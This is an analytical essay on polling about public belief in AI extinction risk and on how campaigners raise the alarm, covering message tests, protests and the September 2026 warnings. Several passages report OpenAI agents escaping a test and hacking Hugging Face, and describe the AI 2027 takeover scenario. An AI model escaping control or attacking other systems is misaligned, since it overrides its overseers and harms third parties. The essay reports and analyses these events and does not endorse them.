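| Belief | The Argument, May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
| Belief | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 2,064 adults | 63% at least moderate |
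| Belief, compared with other threats | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Which of these is the likeliest cause of extinction? | 2,444 adults | 4% AI |
| Concern | YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 20,810 adults | 46% very or somewhat |
| Unprompted thought | Existential Risk Observatory, 2024 or earlier | What are the three likeliest causes of extinction by 2100? | US respondents | About 7% named AI |
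| Salience | The Argument, May–June 2026 | What are your top two issues? | 3,008 registered voters | 6% named AI |

### How likely people think it is

Far fewer people call extinction likely when the question sets a time limit. In April 2023, YouGov asked without one, and 44 per cent of respondents thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods that month, 9 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer. Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which may have drawn people who saw a small but real chance and would have told YouGov "somewhat".

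The word "could" has the opposite effect. In August 2023, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Even someone who thinks the chance is tiny can agree with that. Public First's question is also easy to say yes to. The 63 per cent includes 26 per cent who chose "moderate", which could be a reasonable description of a 5 or 10 per cent risk. Only 37 per cent called the risk significant or almost certain.

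The Yahoo and Argument results are harder to reconcile, because the share of believers was about half as large in the later poll. So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds in eight months. The Argument polled registered voters and Yahoo polled all adults, but that difference would hardly account for a 26-point gap. The wording probably matters more. "Destroy humanity" may suggest a ruined civilisation, while "extinct" means nobody is left. Philosophers and campaigners also blur this distinction, and most respondents have never had a reason to think about it.

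When pollsters ask for a probability, Americans give higher estimates than AI researchers do. Another Rethink Priorities survey found that the public's median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 per cent. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5 per cent, for a question that also covered permanent disempowerment. But the public's most common answer was about 1 per cent, so many people see almost no danger while many others see a great deal.

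### What "concerned" means

YouGov's 46 per cent figure has been tested unusually well. In the first poll, YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility" that AI would end the human race. Just before that, it had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether people supported a six-month pause on some AI development. The pause question quoted technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more pessimistic.

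After feedback from the press and social media, YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause question after the one about extinction. It began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, then presented AI alongside eight other threats. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and 10 per cent did. Again, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned.

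So the earlier questions probably did not create the concern. But YouGov changed several things at once, and opposite effects could have cancelled out. It also still asked how concerned people were about a possibility, which is the wording its critics object to most. Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are concerned about a possibility may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible or that they feel anxious about it. Changing the order of the questions could not reveal which they mean. Someone who gives extinction one chance in a thousand can honestly answer "very concerned" because the end of humanity would be very bad.

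Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Most (72 per cent) worried little or not at all, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot. The question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, so the share who worried a lot about extinction was presumably smaller.

In YouGov's second poll, two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and as many about world war, followed by pandemics (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent). AI came fifth, ahead of an act of God and an asteroid. But a quarter were concerned about an alien invasion and one in ten about all nine threats, so some respondents evidently express concern about whatever the pollster mentions.

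The answers were also inconsistent. More people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46 per cent) than about humanity ending from any cause (43 per cent), although the second includes the first. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific scenario more believable than the general claim that includes it. AI researchers' answers to the AI Impacts survey were inconsistent in the same way.

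Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports the highest figure for concern, with 73 per cent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". "Concerned" is ambiguous, and "could" covers even remote possibilities. More usefully, Quinnipiac also asked which threat concerned people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Many people who say they fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of weapons or dictators, so campaigners who cite the 73 per cent as support for Yudkowsky's argument are claiming too much.

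### What comes to mind without a prompt

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to fill in three blank spaces with the most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change was the most common answer, appearing in 58 per cent of responses, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 per cent) and pandemics (37 per cent). Nine per cent mentioned AI, about as many as mentioned natural disasters and far fewer than the 25 per cent who mentioned asteroids and other cosmic events. The Existential Risk Observatory had asked a similar question and found that 11 per cent mentioned AI in the Netherlands and about 7 per cent in the United States. On this measure, Dutch and British people seem to think about AI extinction roughly as often as Americans do.

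When YouGov gave the British public a list of threats in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17 per cent chose AI or robots. Seeing AI on the list seems to have almost doubled its share compared with Rethink's survey, where people wrote in their answers unprompted. The share for climate change was lower with the list, at 38 per cent compared with 58 per cent unprompted. One reason is that YouGov's respondents typically picked two threats and Rethink's wrote down three. That difference should have lowered the figure for AI too, which makes its rise stronger evidence that the list affected people's answers.

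Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons. People may never have considered AI extinction but find it plausible once they see it on a list, or they may have considered it but fear looking silly. In its 2023 US poll, the organisation had tried to detect such embarrassment by asking people to guess how many others thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13 per cent and the average 18, while 9 per cent said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean some people hid their own belief, or that they misjudged what others believed.

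Rethink's 4 per cent result is low for another reason. Its respondents saw AI on a list but could choose only one threat, and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. The 4 per cent therefore excludes anyone who chose nuclear war but feared AI almost as much.

### What people rank highest

Even fewer people treat AI as a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. The 27 per cent includes 25 per cent who did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent of voters who did both, or roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about 5 or 6 per cent ranked AI in their top two. The figures are rounded and the groups are small, but in this poll voters who thought extinction likely were hardly any more inclined than others to treat AI as a priority.

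The Argument's headline goes too far in saying that these voters don't care. Someone worried about a sick child and a rent increase has already used both choices, and could still rank AI third. People rate AI as very important when pollsters don't make it compete with other issues. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 8 in 10 Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. The figures come from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

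The 6 per cent who rank AI highly may not have extinction in mind either. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks running "24/7" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### Slower, but not necessarily stopped

Large majorities of Americans want AI to develop more carefully, and this holds across many wordings of the question. AP-NORC found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that set caution against the strongest argument for speed, staying ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 voters still preferred caution.

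Support for stopping depends much more on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such measures, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. In Public First's poll, 48 per cent thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause, and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many people who accept a pause when the alternative is to carry on apparently prefer a slowdown when that is an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a September 2026 poll, likewise concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their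 own to harm people.

The details of a proposal can also change poll results, as pollsters found with the six-month pause in 2023. YouGov's first poll found 69 per cent in favour and 13 per cent against. Its second poll randomly gave people one of three wordings. Support was 57 per cent when the question simply described a pause, 61 per cent when it cited the technology leaders' letter and 60 per cent when it added the critics' reply. The arguments made little difference, and random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of separate polls. Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent support with a question that cited leaders on both sides and offered a neutral option, which 20 per cent chose. In every version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

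### One question since 2023

Following a single question over time is the best way to see whether opinion has changed, and YouGov has asked Americans many times how concerned they are about AI ending the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 43 per cent that November, when YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults. By the end of 2024 it was 36 per cent among 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs. It then rose to 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June (YouGov, 2025). The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the last rise is only just large enough to take seriously, but the fall from 2023 to 2024 is clear.

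Concern thus declined while AI systems became much more capable. In April 2023, GPT-4 was new and the open letter calling for a pause was in the headlines, so people may have been reacting more to the news than to the technology. A poll taken in such a month is a poor guide to opinion a year later.

In February and March 2026, YouGov found 41 per cent concerned, but the question was about "a technology" ending the human race and did not name AI, so that figure does not belong in the series. By September 2026, a new division between liberals and conservatives mattered more than the overall level. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while concern among conservatives has barely changed, from 45 per cent to 44.

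The warnings from AI company insiders may have caused the rise in YouGov's latest result, which came the same month, but other polls give little sign of a sudden change in general attitudes. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. It had been 55 per cent in March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), up 11 points from the previous April. AP-NORC's 64 per cent for "too fast" is lower than the 71 per cent that YouGov found in May for The Economist, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports, but these results come from different pollsters, so they do not show a fall. Opinions about extinction may have changed in September while broader opinions of AI stayed much the same.

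It is still unclear whether any rise lasted. AP-NORC's results, published on 8 October, come from its September survey. A later repeat of YouGov's question would be a much better test. The available British poll also dates from the weeks when the story was new. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September, in the same week as a series of warnings.

### How the partisan gap opened

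For years AI was one of the few subjects on which Americans' views almost never differed much by party. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and found that 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47.0 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk to society. Travis M., writing for the research site Clearer Thinking, analysed another set of answers from that month and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose a single threat in 2023, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI (6 per cent to 3 per cent), largely because so many Democrats chose climate change.

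The gap seems to have started opening before September 2026. In YouGov's survey of February and March, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending humanity. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) gives another early sign. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, Republicans were more confident than Democrats.

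The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In Public First's poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A week later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". The second question covers AI's risks in general, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But they are consistent with most Republicans accepting that there is some danger and far fewer feeling strongly about it.

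The obvious explanation is Donald Trump, though Republicans do not seem to have simply followed him. If they had, conservatives' concern should have fallen, but it did not, and nearly all the movement was among liberals. Trump has played down fears about AI and resisted a slowdown, and voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already like or dislike. The reversal that Rutgers found also fits, since it began from a survey taken when a Democrat was president.

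Liberals may also dislike AI for other reasons. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, Democrats were far more concerned than Republicans about technology's effects on the environment (75 per cent to 39) and on economic inequality (70 per cent to 44). People who are angry about data centres may be more likely to say yes when a pollster asks about extinction. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that worry about AI was more strongly correlated with expecting it to be harmful overall than with expecting it to cause extinction.

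The partisan division is still small by American standards. In a 2026 release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the political scientist Matt Levendusky calls the relative lack of polarisation "particularly striking", given how divided the parties are on almost everything else. He thinks either party could gain by persuading the public that it has the right approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI so far, although 67 per cent disapprove of Trump's handling of it.

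### Why belief rarely becomes a priority

Polling may partly create the belief it measures, which would explain why many people say AI could end humanity but few have the risk on their minds. People like to be agreeable, and a question about AI ending humanity implies that sensible people take the idea seriously. Two findings support this explanation: a quarter of Americans say they are concerned about alien invasion, and few people mention AI without a prompt. Rethink Priorities itself warns of "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot when asked.

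But politeness doesn't explain everything. It doesn't explain why almost twice as many people worry about AI as about aliens, or why people who know AI better are more concerned. In 2023, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Fox's question gave people two respectable options, so neither was the polite answer, and most still chose caution. The belief is also consistent with people's other opinions. In Rethink Priorities' data, people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause.

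A second explanation is that the danger seems far from everyday life. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6 per cent of Americans thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1 per cent thought it that risky for themselves. In Clearer Thinking's data, 55 per cent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and just 2.4 per cent worried more for themselves than for society. If these people were thinking of extinction in their own lifetimes, the two answers should match, because extinction would include them. Either they have other harms in mind or they expect the worst harms to come after they die. The difference between Rethink's 10-year and 50-year results suggests that at least some people think extinction is distant.

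Distance would also help explain why fear of AI and heavy use of it go together so easily. In the Yahoo survey, more than half of all respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity, while 85 per cent of chatbot users called the tools at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles finds this combination remarkable, but the two views are compatible. A person can find a chatbot helpful today and fear what its successors will do, and giving up the chatbot would not make those successors any safer.

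Helplessness is the explanation with the least direct evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, a majority expected somebody to develop superhuman AI whether or not they themselves wanted it. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A voter who also sees no difference between the parties on AI has no obvious way to act on a fear of extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may dwell more on threats such as job loss because they can prepare for them. The explanation is plausible, but none of these polls asked people who expect extinction whether they felt powerless, or whether they would rank AI higher if they thought their vote could help.

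Distance is the best-supported explanation, and it implies that salience could rise quickly if the danger came closer. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The magazine's poll hints at the same pattern. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose a ban in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a leading issue. The Argument finished its interviews on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and before September's warnings, so its 6 per cent figure cannot show whether those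 events were enough to make AI a leading issue.

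## How people raise the alarm, and what works

Many people tell pollsters that AI could end humanity, but few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. Campaigners therefore have to make the danger feel urgent as well as believable. They have tried a one-sentence statement, an open letter, a blunt book, a scenario with specific dates, online videos, lobbying and street protest. Few of these methods have been tested, and campaigners ran most of the tests themselves.

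### Statements and signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement relies on the signatories' authority rather than on argument, so readers who cannot judge the technical case can still see who is worried. Because it is so short, people could sign it without agreeing on how a catastrophe might happen or what governments should do, but signing also committed them to nothing. The companies whose leaders signed it continued to develop AI.

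Many Americans agree with the CAIS statement on AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 voters agreed, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports another survey in which 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. This agreement did not lead to much curiosity, though. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement appeared, but had been very low before then. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that search traffic is a rough guide to what the public cares about.

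In March 2023, two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter with a more specific demand, that AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. A specific demand gives journalists something to argue about and officials something to accept or refuse. It also makes failure easy to see, as it was here when no frontier lab paused.

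Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. The signatories' worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Many signed to get the attention of regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

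The sample is small, and the people who replied may differ from those who did not. Still, the interviews show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean fearing extinction, so the 50,000 signatures are a poor measure of how many people fear it. They are better evidence that a broad group of people will call for caution together when each can do so for their own reasons.

### A book, a scenario and online video

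Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its conclusion plainly in the title and does not try to build such a coalition. The book came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Soares has also promoted it in person. At Harvard University in March 2026, he spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for about 35, and then took audience questions.

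Trippenbach and colleagues think the title may drive people away. They draw on terror management theory, a psychological theory that reminders of death make people defend the views they already have. They suspect that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it. But they admit they have no direct experimental evidence that warnings about AI make people defensive in this way.

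*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes step by step how AI systems at a fictional company take over the company's research and soon far surpass humans. In one ending the AI systems kill nearly everyone, and in the other people slow AI development in time. This detail invites sceptics to name the step they reject, which is harder than dismissing a bare prediction. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that this works on the general public, because most people underestimate exponential growth and so find the story unrealistic. Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is, because readers may fall for the conjunction fallacy, as YouGov's respondents did.

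The usual model for a film that changes minds is *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that made an issue more salient. AI campaigners have turned mainly to online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the move to social video as a change of strategy, after about a decade in which wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. One example, a 2025 film of *AI 2027* by the YouTube channel AI in Context, has drawn millions of views.

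Campaigners hope that viewers will trust a presenter they already follow more than an institution they have never heard of. Election research since the 1940s supports this, finding that voters take many of their opinions from trusted people around them. But watching a video requires no commitment, and some campaigners complain that popular videos rarely end by asking viewers to take political action.

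### Lobbying and protest

Lobbyists need to persuade only enough legislators, not the whole public. ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, talks openly about extinction when it lobbies. It says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of the US Congress and their staff and has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. The group makes its case directly in the briefings, and the messages give politicians reason to think voters will notice what they do. These self-reported figures measure the group's activity and don't show how many politicians changed their minds.

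Protest groups try to show that ordinary people care enough to turn up. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023 and named it after the pause letter. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI uses only lawful methods, and its separate American organisation, under Holly Elmore, vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages. In 2024 two former members founded Stop AI, which was willing to break the law peacefully. One of the founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's legal defence team handed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre.

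Civil disobedience attracts reporters because the protesters face visible consequences, but it can also make a cause look extreme. Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's founders from her group over this disagreement about tactics.

Turnout at AI protests has been modest. PauseAI (2026) calls a London march in February 2026 the largest protest to focus specifically on AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says about 300 people took part. The post contrasts this with town meetings about data centres, some of which drew so many people that they had to move outdoors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people near a planned data centre know exactly who can refuse it permission and when. Campaigners can still learn from it, since people are more likely to turn up when they can see a decision they might influence.

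### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

The 2023 statement places AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The comparison conveys the scale of the danger without describing it. It also answers the objection that governments should not spend money on a disaster that has never happened. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, yet states negotiate treaties and pay inspectors to prevent one.

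People can picture a nuclear war or a pandemic because they have seen or lived through something similar, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when *The Day After* was shown, schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of adults remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. They add that people with such memories built the movement that led to the first nuclear treaties. Covid-19 similarly gave nearly everyone experience of a pandemic.

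The comparison also encourages people to rank the three threats, and AI usually loses, as it did in Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024). Among Americans who rejected the statement, many said other dangers were more pressing, and 23.4 per cent did not believe AI would cause extinction.

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons and pandemics also doesn't settle what governments should do. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and serve few purposes, so governments can count them and restrict who makes them. People who want a treaty against superintelligence will prefer this comparison. Most pandemics have no makers to restrict, so governments prepare for them with monitoring, vaccines and hospital beds, and people who want resilience will prefer that comparison. Neither involves a product that more than a billion people find useful, so both understate what people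 would lose if AI were halted. The comparisons are much more useful for showing that a danger can deserve public money even if it is unlikely in any given year than for choosing policies.

### Eighteen messages in competition

The best-known test of campaign messages comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. It surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at the foundation, wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

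If researchers simply ask people to rate messages about danger, many rate them all highly. Seismic used a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, to avoid this. Each person saw four of the 18 messages, picked the most compelling and the least compelling, and repeated the exercise 15 times with different random sets. On average, each person therefore saw each message about three times. In its simplest form, the score for a message is

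score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

A message shown 900 times, and chosen 300 times as most compelling and 120 times as least compelling, would score +0.2. A score of zero means people chose the message as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The messages about children had the least variation in their scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. According to the study's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

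MaxDiff shows which messages people prefer, not whether any of them works. Every set produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores across all 18 messages must average about zero. Some theme has to come first and another last, regardless of how many messages would persuade people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues showed that existential risk is less compelling than the alternatives, but they go too far when they call it "ineffective".

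With only three messages per theme, a single badly written one can also lower a theme's average considerably. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real, did so poorly that without it the theme would have averaged zero. Respondents also only said what might move them, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything. Seismic's own focus groups give reason for caution about the winning theme, jobs. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

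A British experiment supports Seismic's ranking. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction moved people least, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Random assignment and a preregistered plan make this stronger evidence than a choice between slogans, but the experiment still measured willingness rather than action. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, warned that the research might fail because messages that work in an experiment may not mobilise anyone outside it.

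### An hour with the argument

Soares's event at Harvard gave people about an hour, much longer than a campaign message, which may last ten seconds. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered a survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match 89 who did both. The main question, adapted from the AI Impacts survey, was about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this was a shift of only one answer range, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80. People chose from seven ranges instead of giving exact figures, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (61 per cent) did not change their answer, while 29 people moved up and six moved down.

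The effect was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one, with an average rise of 12 points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The moderator had suggested that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, and experts may have been more willing to consider that point. But only two experts changed their estimates, which could easily be chance.

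Attendees also became more confident in their estimates. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

The survey has serious limitations as evidence of what persuades the public. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and before it began, half of them thought catastrophe was at least roughly as likely as not. Those who left early, perhaps because they were unconvinced, are missing from the matched results. There was no comparison group and no follow-up a month later. Soares himself and the moderator, Greg Kestin, wrote the survey, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. The result also depends on one speaker at one event.

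The Harvard result is still compatible with Seismic's. Talking about extinction may be a poor way to get the attention of people who are thinking about their jobs, but may persuade people who have already agreed to listen. Neither study measured whether anyone took action afterward.

### Speak plainly, or start with harms people feel?

Campaigners draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. ControlAI will not support policies that leave extinction out. One reason is that the harms a campaign describes influence which laws are proposed. A law that protects children from chatbots might leave a frontier lab free to build superintelligence, and voters who had heard only about children would think the problem was solved. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns about present harms could stall at age limits or content warnings. Speaking plainly about extinction can also make the idea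 respectable over time, because politicians seldom repeat a claim that sounds eccentric until enough other people have said it.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to begin with AI's harms to jobs, children and relationships. They argue that the rules people would demand in response, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, could also reduce catastrophic risks. Their model is environmentalism, which joined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy into a lasting political cause. They offer this as an analogy, not a forecast, and say that campaigners would have to make the connection deliberately.

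Critics say this approach hides the campaigners' real concern. An organisation that exists to prevent extinction but talks in public only about jobs is misleading the people it asks for support. If they find out, they may distrust what it says about both. Defenders reply that the harms to workers and children are real, and that nobody has to begin with their most alarming belief. These are good reasons to raise extinction later, but not to leave it out altogether.

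Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. The US consultancy played them the scripts in July and August 2026, and they used dials to register their reactions as they listened. The most successful script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then told the story of the OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, moved on to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation. Listeners heard the whole argument and could reject any part of it, but they should still be careful not to trust a campaigner about superintelligence just because the campaigner is right about electricity bills.

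An earlier version of the script cited warnings from Altman, Amodei and Musk instead of the Hugging Face story. Liberals found those warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The new version had what Engagious calls a "sizable persuasive effect". It horrified many listeners, most of whom had not heard of the incident. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it made other changes at the same time, including an open admission that the danger sounds like science fiction.

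Its first round also found that people supported all six of the policies it tested, including a required "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they feared catastrophe. Advocates of those rules may therefore not need to mention extinction to win support. But a permanent ban on superintelligence would be difficult to explain without mentioning it.

### What September 2026 changed

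Eleven months after Seismic's test, extinction became one of the most discussed subjects on the internet. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, and his post passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Republican and Democratic-aligned senators responded within about two days. That month, YouGov found that liberals were much more worried about AI ending humanity than in 2023, but conservatives were not.

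People engaged with existential risk in enormous numbers, which is strong evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' broadest claim, that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with it. Their narrower finding, that Americans find messages about jobs and children more compelling, may well still be true, since millions of people can read a frightening post and still care more about their jobs. Nobody has repeated the test since September.

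The timing gives some support to Seismic's strategy. Lichtenberg notes that similar earlier warnings spread far less than Coxon's. A resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, public opinion turned firmly against data centres. By September, 64 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg suggests that anger over this local grievance had made people readier to listen to a warning about everyone's future.

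But he also describes an explanation that has little to do with strategy. In an "availability cascade", people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and each person who repeats it makes others more likely to repeat it too. A small accident of timing can start one. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views don't show that Coxon was right, or that the next campaigner who speaks as plainly will be heard.

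The Hugging Face incident probably matters more for campaigners than the number of views. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction messages were weak partly because people could recall no example of the danger, and they made an exception for nuclear war because it had one. By that reasoning, a real case of AI agents escaping and attacking other companies should make the danger easier to believe, and Engagious's groups reacted that way. Together, the two studies suggest that people resist abstract accounts of extinction more than the subject itself. Concern could fall if the incident fades from memory, as concern did after the 2023 headlines.

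### When alarm does harm

Warnings of extinction can make people fatalistic. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that stories move people to act when they have a victim to save and a part for the listener to play, and that a story in which everyone dies has neither. The low willingness to act in Social Change Lab's experiment fits this account, but people could also simply have disbelieved the warning. At Harvard, people who heard an hour of bad news became more convinced that the problem should be a priority. Despair doesn't usually have that effect, but nobody asked them whether they felt able to help. Warnings that include a practical request are probably safer than those that end with the prediction.

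Fatalism can also come from exaggerating how badly things are going. The same post says that public concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, and attributes the figures to Seismic. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who work with Seismic's data, describe concern as steady at around 60 per cent.

Campaigners can also lose credibility when a forecast fails. The 2023 statement gives no date, so events can hardly refute it before it is too late to matter. *AI 2027* has a year in its title. The scenario never presented that date as certain, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo said his usual answer was now "around 2030". Changing a forecast as evidence arrives is good practice, but most people will remember the title. If 2028 arrives without superintelligence, critics will cite the scenario against people who never endorsed it. Kokotajlo and his coauthors accepted that risk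 so that people could check their story, and a forecast with no date would have been less useful to anyone trying to prepare.

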